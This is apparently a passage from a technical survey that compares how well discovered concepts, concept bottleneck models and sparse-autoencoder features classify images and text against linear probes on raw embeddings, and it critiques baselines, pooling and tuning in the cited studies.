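For classification, the most important comparison is with the "No concept" classifier, which uses the raw embeddings. Stein and colleagues report that CCE beats it by a large margin on birds and lesions, and suggest that CCE's concepts "might be more relevant" to the tasks than the raw embeddings. The raw accuracies appear only in their chart. In its summary of the work, DebugML more cautiously describes the result as an improvement over baseline methods.

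On birds, CCE's classifier had 100 concepts, while the raw classifier had all of CLIP's 512 or more dimensions. By the linear equivalence described earlier, CCE's classifier was therefore limited to a smaller set of rules, yet according to the chart it was more accurate. Apart from whatever the scaling to length 1 contributed, training the raw classifier must have failed to produce a good rule that was available to it.

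The raw classifier could have missed that rule by overfitting. Because the bird dataset has 200 species, the raw classifier must fit at least 102,400 weights from fewer than 12,000 images, while a classifier on 100 concept scores fits only 20,000. If overfitting is the cause, a stronger penalty on the raw weights might close the gap.

The opposite failure is just as possible, because a penalty on weights most affects inputs with small values. If the embeddings have length 1, a typical entry among 512 is about 0.04, while cosines with well-chosen directions can be much larger. The same penalty, or stopping training early, would then limit the raw classifier more than the concept classifier. Rescaling the embeddings, weakening the penalty or training for longer would address this.

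Stein and colleagues don't state which penalty they used for the classifier trained on raw embeddings, or whether they tuned it. They followed an earlier recipe for training linear classifiers on concept scores. That recipe may not suit raw embeddings, especially if it includes an L1 penalty, which helps only when the label depends on a few inputs.

The other methods' results give some idea of how much of CCE's margin over the raw embeddings could be specific to CCE. On birds, PCA is the weakest of the unsupervised methods, 3.8 points behind CCE. If CCE beats the raw embeddings by more than 3.8 points, every other unsupervised method in the table beats them too, and the shared part of the gain must come from something PCA also provides, such as fewer inputs or a better scale. If the margin is smaller than 3.8 points, at least PCA does worse than the raw embeddings. Either way, CCE leads the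 next-best method by only 0.68 points on birds and 0.40 on lesions.

PCA on the lesions is also the closest result in the table to a raw baseline. Some versions of CLIP have embeddings of 512 numbers, and 500 principal components keep nearly all of such an embedding. If Stein and colleagues used one of these versions, the PCA classifier could express almost every rule that a classifier trained on the raw embeddings could, and its 77.42 percent accuracy would be a fair guess at how well this training procedure does on the raw embeddings. CCE is 2.6 points higher. With 500 concepts in 512 dimensions, that difference would depend much more on how each set of scores interacts with the training procedure than on which information the scores contain.

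### Is composability the reason?

Stein and colleagues measured composability on small labelled subsets (261 birds and 1,125 statements) and classification accuracy on the full datasets. They reported only composability for CLEVR and only accuracy for the lesions and posts. They didn't measure classification accuracy in any of the ablations, so the results don't show whether a less compositional version of CCE makes a worse classifier.

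The published tables can at least be compared for the birds and the statements. The rank correlations below are calculated from those tables and cover CCE and the four other unsupervised methods. A value of 1 means that a measure puts the methods in the same order as downstream accuracy does, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

| Measure on the labelled subset | Birds | Statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
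| How well the parts predict the combination (MAP) | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| How well the parts rebuild the embedding | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Closeness of single concepts to the true vectors | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Downstream accuracy tracks the accuracy of single concepts more closely than it tracks either measure of composability. On the bird dataset, ranking the methods by MAP score nearly reverses their ranking by downstream accuracy. PCA has the best MAP score and the worst classifier, while semi-NMF has the worst MAP score and the second-best classifier. Five methods and two datasets are far too few to establish any relationship, and the statement accuracies all lie within 0.8 points of one another. But under the argument that composability matters more than individual accuracy, we would expect the opposite pattern, and the study has no other data that bear on that argument.

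There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that composability raises accuracy. By Ng's result on rotations, a classifier with an L2 penalty would do equally well if CCE's scores were rotated into meaningless blends of "white", "small" and everything else, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the individual vectors add up to meaningful combinations. CCE could still help by finding subspaces in which the data form clusters, since classes may follow clusters, but that benefit would come from the search, not from composability. With an L1 penalty, rotation can change accuracy, and repeating the study with rotated scores would be a simple way to find out whether it does here.

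Stein and colleagues include random vectors in their composability tables but not in the accuracy table, though testing them there would have taken little compute. The omission is serious for the lesions, because scores on 500 random vectors preserve most or all of the information in a 512-number embedding. A linear classifier trained on those scores might do nearly as well as one trained on CCE's.

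### Few concepts and long running times

Stein and colleagues found that CCE did poorly with a small number of concepts and overtook the other methods only as the number grew. This is unexpected, because a few compositional concepts can stand for many combinations and so ought to be most useful when the dictionary is small.

The search order may explain this, because CCE takes all K concepts from one subspace before moving to the next. With K at 20, a dictionary of 20 concepts would cover only one attribute, which may not be one the task needs. CCE found concepts such as birds in hands, framed pictures of birds and newsgroup posts that end in "...". These are real regularities and they combine sensibly ("white birds" plus "birds in hands" gives white birds in hands), but they help little in telling species apart. PCA's leading components spread over whatever varies most, which is safer when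 there are few vectors.

This also weakens the explanation that CCE's gains came from giving the classifier fewer inputs to overfit, because CCE should then have done best with small dictionaries.

CCE is slow as well:

| Running time in seconds | Birds | Statements | Lesions | Posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCE | 207 | 1,575 | 7,461 | 7,947 |
| Semi-NMF | 26 | 195 | 166 | 935 |
| Dictionary learning | 52 | 89 | 368 | 242 |
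| PCA | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

On the posts, CCE ran for more than two hours and produced a less accurate classifier than PCA did in three seconds. A researcher runs CCE only once per dataset, so the runtime isn't prohibitive, but that time could also go into tuning a probe on the raw embeddings.

### Later comparisons

There seems to be no published replication of the classification study, and later comparisons of discovery methods have mostly covered other techniques and questions. *FACE* (2025) introduces an NMF method and compares it with two others, ICE and CRAFT, and with ACE. It measures faithfulness, which is how strongly a network's predictions respond when concepts are inserted or deleted. ACE scored far below the NMF methods on an image network, ResNet-34. In Stein and colleagues' table, however, ACE beats semi-NMF on lesions by more than two points. The networks and data differ,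 but a method's faithfulness appears to be a poor guide to how well a classifier will do with that method's concepts.

*ConSim* (2025) tests whether concept explanations make a model's predictions easier to anticipate. It compares PCA, NMF, independent component analysis and singular value decomposition with a baseline that uses each dimension of the embedding as a concept. This baseline serves the same purpose as "No concept" does for Stein and colleagues, but *ConSim* measures how well the explanations work, so its result can't confirm or refute a gain in classification accuracy.

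## What happens in image classifiers built on discovered concepts?

Most image classifiers that use concepts are *concept bottleneck models*. Researchers usually build them to make predictions easier to explain, and accept some loss of accuracy. In the studies covered here, bottlenecks made from discovered concepts mostly score a little below a linear probe on the same embeddings. They beat the probe by more than a few tenths of a point only in a 2025 comparison, which used lightly tuned probes.

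### The bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept layer computes concept scores from the image's embedding, and a classifier, usually linear, predicts the class from those scores alone. In a linear classifier, each concept contributes its score times its weight, so a person can see which concepts a prediction depends on. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "black mask across eyes" contributes 4.64 to the prediction "great grey shrike" and "gray body with white underparts" contributes 1.75.

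Koh and colleagues, who named the design in 2020, needed people to label the concepts in the training images. The post-hoc bottlenecks of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) needed less labelling. They attach to an existing network and learn each concept from a few example images or, with CLIP, from a word. But they lost a lot of accuracy. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 77.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 52.0 percent on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. A linear probe on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP gets 88.7 and 70.3 percent, though those figures come from a different paper.

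Newer concept bottleneck models avoid concept labels in one of two ways. Some, including LF-CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM, use a language model to list the visible features of each class and a vision model to detect them. The list can include things no image can show, such as "warm to the touch", which De Santis and colleagues found in a list for skin lesions. Other models discover the concepts in the network's own embeddings.

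### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, took the second route. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of a large general image collection. To name a latent, they compared its concept vector with CLIP's text embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words and picked the closest. They then froze the autoencoder and trained a linear classifier on the latents, with an L1 penalty, for each of four datasets. The dictionary is therefore the same for every task. (Places365 is a set of scenes, such as junkyards and glaciers.)

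| CLIP version | Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

The bottleneck is less accurate than the linear probe in six of the eight comparisons, ties in one and wins one by 0.1 points. The tie and the win are both on Places365, the only dataset for which Rao and colleagues didn't take the probe's accuracy from earlier work, so the losses elsewhere may partly reflect better-tuned probes. The average loss is still under one point, which is small for a classifier whose inputs are named concepts.

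However, this classifier has many inputs. The ResNet-50 version has 8,192 latents, and their activations aren't very sparse. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, ran the method on a larger CLIP model and counted about 615 active latents per image, compared with only 768 numbers in that model's embedding.

### More concepts help, whatever they mean

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how well a classifier can do with concept vectors drawn at random. Take any linear probe with weights w on an embedding of d numbers, and let a linear classifier imitate it using k random concept scores. The mean squared difference between the two outputs is, on average over the random draws, at most

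λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is below d, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the variance of the embeddings along their most variable direction. The classifier can reproduce only the part of the probe that lies in the span of the concept vectors, and for random vectors that part holds, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. With 512 dimensions, 128 random concepts lose 75 percent of the squared length, 256 lose half and 512 lose nothing.

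Accuracy recovers with fewer concepts than this, because the correct class only has to score higher than the others. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half as many concepts as dimensions were enough to keep the original accuracy, even when the concepts were random words.

*Leakage* occurs when concept scores help a classifier for reasons unrelated to what the concepts mean. Alshami and colleagues give an example, though it uses human-labelled concepts. Their PartImageNet data has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which are coarse body and object parts. A classifier given the correct list of parts in each image gets about 12 percent of the images right. "Hard" bottlenecks, which pass on only yes or no for each concept, get 9 to 10 percent. "Soft" bottlenecks, which pass on continuous values, get 71 to 75 percent, close to the 77 percent of an unrestricted network, so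 most of their accuracy can't come from information about which parts are present.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing bottlenecks only when their classifiers use equally few concepts. Their measure, the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. If three classes have 4, 5 and 6 nonzero weights, the NEC is 5, however large the dictionary is. To reach a chosen NEC, they first train the classifier with a penalty strong enough to make every weight zero. They then weaken the penalty step by step until the NEC is close to the target, and remove the smallest weights. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

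A low NEC should limit leakage because a single random direction carries little information. If a 512-dimensional embedding varies equally in all directions, five random concepts capture about 1 percent of a probe's squared length. Even if the classifier can pick the best five out of 512, they capture only about 8 percent. A concept that matches the class can capture far more.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a concept layer whose weights they never trained. They compared it with LF-CBM and with their own method, VLG-CBM, in which an object detector marks the listed features in the training images and a concept layer learns from those marks. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

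| Dataset and network | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 77.45 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 47.21 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 39.63 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| Birds (CUB), CLIP | 25.37 | 40.13 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 61.97 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Birds (CUB), ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 73.44 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

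In the first five rows, the measure distinguishes VLG-CBM's concepts from random ones, which fall well behind at an NEC of 5 and partly catch up as the limit loosens. It nearly fails in the last row, where random concepts get 68.91 percent, 15 points better than LF-CBM and only 7 points worse than VLG-CBM. This is probably because the ResNet-18 used there had already learned to tell the 200 bird species apart. If its embeddings form a tight group for each species, an image's position along a few arbitrary directions may be enough to identify its species.

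VLG-CBM also has a kind of leakage that a low NEC can't prevent. To save computing time, it looks for a feature only in images of the classes the language model listed it for. If "long tail" is listed for just one species, it is labelled absent from every other bird, and a detector trained on those labels learns to recognise the species. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the features with nonsense such as "bird pizza", the classifier still came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they searched for every feature in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both nonsense and real features.

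### Discovered concepts against written ones

Discovered concepts beat language-model-written ones at an equal budget in a comparison by De Santis and colleagues, but the source of the image labels also differed. Their method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of the network it is meant to explain. GPT-4.1 looks at images that do and don't activate a latent, suggests a name for the concept, and then labels it as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. These labels are then used to train a new concept layer. De Santis and colleagues don't feed the latents straight to the classifier because a name is only a guess at what a latent responds to.

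They set the budget with a variant of NEC called the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), which is the average number of concepts needed to account for 95 percent of a class's score, ignoring signs. It allows a larger vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 leaves room for at most 15 concepts in total. These are the accuracies at an NCC of 5:

| Classifier | Source of concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
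| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted network | none | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | discovered | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM, searching all images | written | 69.12 | 64.55 | too costly |
| LF-CBM | written | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | discovered | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |

M-CBM beats the best of the written concept lists by 4.6 points on birds, 8.2 on lesions and 10.0 on ImageNet. Averaged over NCC budgets from 5 to 30, the leads shrink to 1.9, 2.9 and 4.6. On birds, M-CBM does about as well with random words as with real concepts once the NCC reaches 10, so real concepts help there only at tight budgets.

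GPT-4.1 labelled the images for M-CBM, while an object detector labelled them for VLG-CBM, and this difference matters a lot. When De Santis and colleagues switched to open-source models for naming concepts and labelling images, M-CBM fell to 71.40 percent on birds, 67.33 on lesions and 56.76 on ImageNet. The bird and lesion results still beat the written lists, but the ImageNet result is more than five points below LF-CBM. A fair test would have GPT-4.1 label the images using both vocabularies.

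Discover-then-Name comes last in all three columns, so discovering concepts is not enough by itself to beat a written list. On ImageNet, its accuracy falls from 79.5 percent with no limit on concepts to 60.2 percent with about five per decision, so it nearly matched the linear probe only by combining many latents. Its dictionary also comes from general images and has few concepts that distinguish one sparrow from another.

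Cagliyan and colleagues ran a cleaner swap, in which only the concept list changed. Their own classifier works on text. A vision-language model describes each image in several captions, a filter removes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from what remains. They then collect the phrases whose removal most reduces the score of the correct class. This procedure uses class labels and never looks inside an image classifier, so it is concept discovery only in a loose sense. Putting these phrases into VLG-CBM in place of the written list gave the following accuracies at an NEC of 5:

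| Concept list | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a language model | 88.55 | 65.73 | 75.79 |
| Mined from captions | 88.87 | 66.13 | 76.25 |

The mined list scores higher in all three comparisons, but the largest difference amounts to about 27 of the roughly 5,800 bird images, and there are no error bars. The figures for the written list match those of Srivastava and colleagues exactly, so Cagliyan and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the method. A larger problem is that they kept the VLG-CBM procedure unchanged. If that procedure looks for each feature only in its own classes, a good list and a nonsense one would barely differ in score. This restriction may also explain why the mined list scores 0.2 points above the linear probe on CIFAR-10, where both use the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

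### What unsupervised bottlenecks rely on

CBM-Bench covers five concept bottleneck models that discover their own concepts. Three use sparse autoencoders, including Discover-then-Name. Of the other two, one clusters image segments and the other learns concept maps using CLIP. Each method uses its own image network, and the accuracy table doesn't include linear probes on those networks, so differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the concepts.

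The benchmark is more useful for showing how the classifiers use their concepts. Alshami and colleagues ranked the concepts for each class by how much removing them changed the correct class's score, then deleted them in that order. Accuracy collapsed after a few deletions for most methods, even for Discover-then-Name with its 615 active latents. CFM was the exception on birds and PartImageNet. Its accuracy fell gradually, although only about 90 of its latents are active per image. The number of active latents is therefore a poor guide to how many a decision depends on.

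Alshami and colleagues also checked whether a concept points to similar-looking regions in different images. Consistency was low for all five methods, especially when the objects' parts were small. The two methods with *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, most often had latents with a single visual meaning. They didn't test whether this makes a classifier more accurate.

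### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The strongest evidence that discovered features can beat raw ones in image models comes from Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained autoencoders on the final embeddings of three networks, using the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, and then fitted one linear layer to the raw embeddings and another to the latents. There was no naming step and no limit on the number of latents. They tested both layers on ordinary ImageNet images and on four sets that differ from the training data. Each cell gives the accuracy on raw embeddings, then on latents:

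| Network | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Deliberately hard photographs | Art and cartoons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 83.23 → 83.84 | 75.00 → 75.46 | 62.18 → 63.38 | 58.19 → 61.83 | 75.15 → 66.31 |
| CLIP | 79.67 → 81.85 | 70.16 → 72.54 | 53.50 → 53.83 | 42.07 → 39.56 | 57.54 → 55.77 |
| ResNet | 80.14 → 78.28 | 68.61 → 66.38 | 28.75 → 25.37 | 5.00 → 2.61 | 27.34 → 23.21 |

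Olson and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders generalise better than the original embeddings. But in their table, the autoencoders' latents do worse than the embeddings in seven of the twelve comparisons on changed data, with a gap of almost nine points for DINOv2 on art and cartoons.

On ordinary ImageNet images, using the latents improves accuracy for two of the three networks. With CLIP, accuracy rises by 2.18 points, which means about 1,090 more of the 50,000 test images are classified correctly, far too many to be due to chance. ResNet's drop in accuracy is understandable, because its training had already shaped the final embedding to suit a linear ImageNet classifier.

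The gains for CLIP and DINOv2 could come from the training settings. Olson and colleagues trained all the linear layers with identical settings, which may suit the latents better because their values have a different scale. They acknowledge in a footnote that more tuning might raise the raw scores and that they lacked the resources to do it. The same doubt applies to CCE's reported lead on birds and lesions.

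An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did about as well as the raw embeddings, so a wider layer with a ReLU isn't enough to produce the gain. But the penalty also changes the scale of the latents, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of sparsity. With 1.2 million labelled images, the raw probe is unlikely to have fallen behind for lack of labels. The remaining explanations are that it was poorly tuned or that the encoder's nonlinearity allows a rule that the raw probe can't express.

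## Do sparse autoencoder features beat raw activations in language models?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features mostly do not beat raw activations. In the largest comparison, which covered 113 classification tasks, adding SAE probes to the ordinary classifiers a researcher could choose from slightly lowered average performance. Several smaller studies found that SAE features did better, but in most of them the SAE probe could use every token of the text, while the raw probe used only the last token or combined the tokens in a way that works poorly for raw activations.

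### A bioweapons classifier

The dispute began in October 2024 with an Anthropic research note, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They used activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and, in a separate run, an SAE with a million latents trained on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one called "human".

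On the synthetic sets, SAE probes did about as well as raw probes or slightly better, as long as they used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. On the "human" set, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum, and with Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues suspected that max-pooling had overfitted to the synthetic prompts, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They described raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

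They found a larger gap on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. The SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, and the raw probe had 0.90. The difference is sizeable, but it comes from a single dataset, and the SAE's dictionary was trained on data that was 90 percent biology.

In the note, Bricken and colleagues also studied the residual, x − x̂, which is the part of an embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They trained a classifier on the residual and gave its predictions to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap where the SAE probe had been behind. More surprisingly, a classifier on the residual alone did about as well as one on the latents or the raw activations.

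They suggested that the L1 penalty causes this by making latents too small. If a latent is 8 when it should be 10, the residual still contains the concept vector with a weight of 2, which a linear classifier can scale up. The residual may therefore contain faint copies of concepts the SAE found, as well as information it missed.

### Pooled and binarised features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger positive result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used three versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for those models. Their main tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages.

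Let fₜ be the list of latents for token t. They added the lists over all tokens,

F = Σₜ fₜ

and then replaced each entry of F with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression received the whole list of zeros and ones, with no selection of latents. Because the sum comes before the cut-off, a latent with the value 0.3 on each of five tokens counts as present (its total is 1.5), although it never exceeds 1 on any single token.

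The classifiers were scored with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. On the toxicity data, the binarised features scored between 0.85 and 0.90 as the amount of training data varied, while a probe on raw activations scored between 0.80 and 0.85.

That raw probe read only the last token. A toxic word early in a message contributes directly to F, but the raw probe can detect it only if the language model carried the information to that token. The five-point gap therefore mixes the effect of the SAE with the effect of reading the whole message.

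Gallifant and colleagues also tried many combinations of layer, dictionary width and pooling rule, and some of their claims rest on the best results. In their test of transfer between languages, the full set of SAE features reached the highest scores, but its scores varied a lot. Small sets of features chosen by the difference between class means scored higher on average and varied less. A researcher can benefit from a peak score only if they know in advance which combination will produce it.

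### 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on a much wider range of problems. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks include whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and both the SAE probes and the raw-activation probes used only the last token.

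With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the quiver-of-arrows procedure picked an SAE probe over the five types of raw classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The best raw classifier also outperformed the best SAE probe in a direct comparison, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the SAE probes' weaker results.

Among the classifiers trained on raw activations, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC, ahead of the small neural networks and boosted trees. This leaves little room for an SAE to help by letting a linear classifier use rules that it couldn't express on the embedding. If many tasks needed such rules, the nonlinear classifiers should have found some of them.

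Loss of information fits the results better. SAE probes improved when they used more latents and when the SAE kept more latents active per token. The total number of latents in the dictionary barely mattered.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to lose when labels were plentiful. Their hope was that a basis of meaningful concepts would help in harder conditions, so they tried four:

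| Condition | What they changed | How they compared | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Raw logistic regression against one SAE probe | No gain |
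| Shifted inputs | Eight altered test sets | Raw logistic regression against one SAE probe | Raw usually better |

SAE probes did get chosen in the harder conditions, on up to 40 datasets, but they didn't raise the average when they were.

The result with few labels is the most damaging for SAEs, because theory predicts the clearest gains there. The way the probe selects latents may partly explain the result. It keeps the 128 latents whose class means differ most, but those differences are hard to estimate from a handful of examples. With five positive and five negative examples and 16,000 latents of normally distributed noise, about 128 latents will have class means that differ by more than 1.7 standard deviations by chance. A useful latent with a true difference of 2 standard deviations would probably be selected, but so would more than a hundred useless ones.

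The core findings held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, although SAE probes gained more on a few tasks there than on any Gemma task. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so their better reconstruction had not clearly led to better probes.

### The "living room" latent

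One of the shifted tasks is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, which an automatic description linked to living rooms and parlours, did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64.

They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. So it had been detecting an English phrase, and the English test data could not have shown the difference.

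They also tested whether the SAE probes failed because of irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then removed the low-ranked ones. AUC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but didn't improve for the third. These gains are much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

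The descriptions were not a reliable guide either. In the living room task, the latent that the language model ranked last, one for objects used in scientific experiments, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65. With only 300 test texts, 0.65 is indistinguishable from 0.64, but the latent with the ideal description had no advantage.

### A grammar dataset with wrong labels

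The most promising case for SAE probes involved CoLA, a widely used set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences and predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked at its apparent mistakes, they found many of the labels were wrong. For example, CoLA lists "He will can go" as grammatical.

They had three large language models label 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By that standard, 25 percent of the original labels were wrong. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the corrected ones. All the classifiers had about the same accuracy overall. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the probe on 128 latents and then the probe on raw activations.

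Most of the latent's advantage on the mislabelled sentences follows from arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that the latent captures grammar better. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences have wrong labels. A classifier that reproduces every label is right on the 750 correctly labelled sentences and wrong on the other 250. A second classifier with the same overall accuracy might be right on 100 of the mislabelled sentences and 650 of the others. It does better on the mislabelled sentences only because it follows the labels less closely, and it does worse on the correctly labelled ones. Since overall accuracy was about equal here, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

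A probe that doesn't reproduce label errors is still useful for finding them, but the raw probe could find them too. Kantamneni and colleagues listed the sentences labeled grammatical that the raw probe most confidently called ungrammatical, and they again found sentences that really were ungrammatical.

### How much of the dispute is about pooling

Bricken and colleagues pooled their features over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues at first used only the last token for both SAE and raw-activation probes. In that setup, SAE probes did better on 2.2 percent of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE latents raised this share to 19.6 percent, and adding attention pooling to the raw-activation probes lowered it to 8.7 percent.

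The percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, although the paper speaks of 60. So the change from 19.6 to 8.7 percent would come down to five datasets. The individual AUCs are more informative:

| Task | Raw, last token | Best SAE probe | Raw, attention-pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is this text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
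| Is this physical common-sense answer right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Is this question about someone's beliefs? | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The "best SAE probe" here is whichever of six versions scored highest on the test set, which biases the comparison in favor of SAEs. It beats the last-token probe on the Manhattan and hate speech tasks, so comparing only those two probes would suggest that SAE features help. The attention-pooled probe removes that advantage on both tasks and is well ahead on the Manhattan task. On the question about beliefs, the SAE probe stays slightly ahead.

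Bricken and colleagues pooled their raw activations too, but with max-pooling, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the SAE advantage to this choice. Kantamneni's team couldn't test this explanation on the bioweapons prompts because they had no access to them.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarising the latents, as Gallifant and colleagues had done, and it made results worse. But their method was slightly different. They binarised the maximum of each latent and used 128 latents, while Gallifant and colleagues binarised the sum and used all of them. A latent that is weakly active on many tokens would count with the sum but not with the maximum.

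In their October 2026 critical survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters, because changing it within a single study changed the result, but they don't claim that it explains the whole conflict. Both studies examined pooling, so pooling alone can't account for the difference. Gallifant and colleagues suspected that their tasks and their way of selecting features contributed. Nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment of testing an attention-pooled probe on raw activations from their toxicity data.

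### What pooling adds at OpenAI

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used a much larger SAE than most researchers can train. The SAE had 512,000 latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing tested four tasks in April 2025: detecting harassment, detecting violence, spotting false answers to factual questions and judging whether a film review was positive.

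Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooled SAE probes generally beat a raw last-token probe, and that max-pooling the raw activations made raw probes worse. They recommend SAE probes when there is no computing time to spare while the model is running, which makes their study the most favourable to SAEs of the larger ones. But they didn't test an attention-pooled raw probe either.

Tillman and Mossing ran an experiment that helps locate the source of the gain. They compared max-pooling an SAE's latents with max-pooling its *pre-activations*, the weighted sums that the encoder computes for each latent before it sets small values to zero, and found no substantial difference.

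This is expected, because a cut-off never reverses the order of two values. The maximum is the same whether it is taken before or after the cut-off, except that small values become zero. The sparsity of the latents therefore added little to the classifier. The gain came from taking a maximum along useful directions. The SAE already provided half a million of these, whereas an attention-pooled probe would have to learn its direction from the labels.

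The exception was film reviews, on which the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the raw last-token probe when labels were few. Tillman and Mossing think the language model concentrates the information needed to classify a review at the last token, so other tokens mainly add noise. A probe on last-token pre-activations did about as well as the raw probe, as expected, because it is a linear probe on the same embedding.

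A simpler method often worked as well or better. They added a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained an ordinary raw probe on the last token after it. This method needed the fewest labels, and with plenty of labels it performed about as well as the SAE probe. Combining the two added almost nothing. They think the question makes the language model collect the relevant information at the last token, much as max-pooling gathers it from across the text for the latents. The drawback is that the model must process extra text for every question.

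### Massive activations

SAE probes might also lose because the dictionaries are flawed. In many language models, a few numbers in the embedding become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, found that these values can put between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in a middle layer along a single direction.

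To get a low error, an SAE has to reconstruct the dominant direction well, but many different mixtures of latents can do this, and each training run produces its own. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the language model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run. The usual quality score, the share of total variance an SAE accounts for, is also misleading. One set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 99.96 percent but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

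The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that reappear in another run from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

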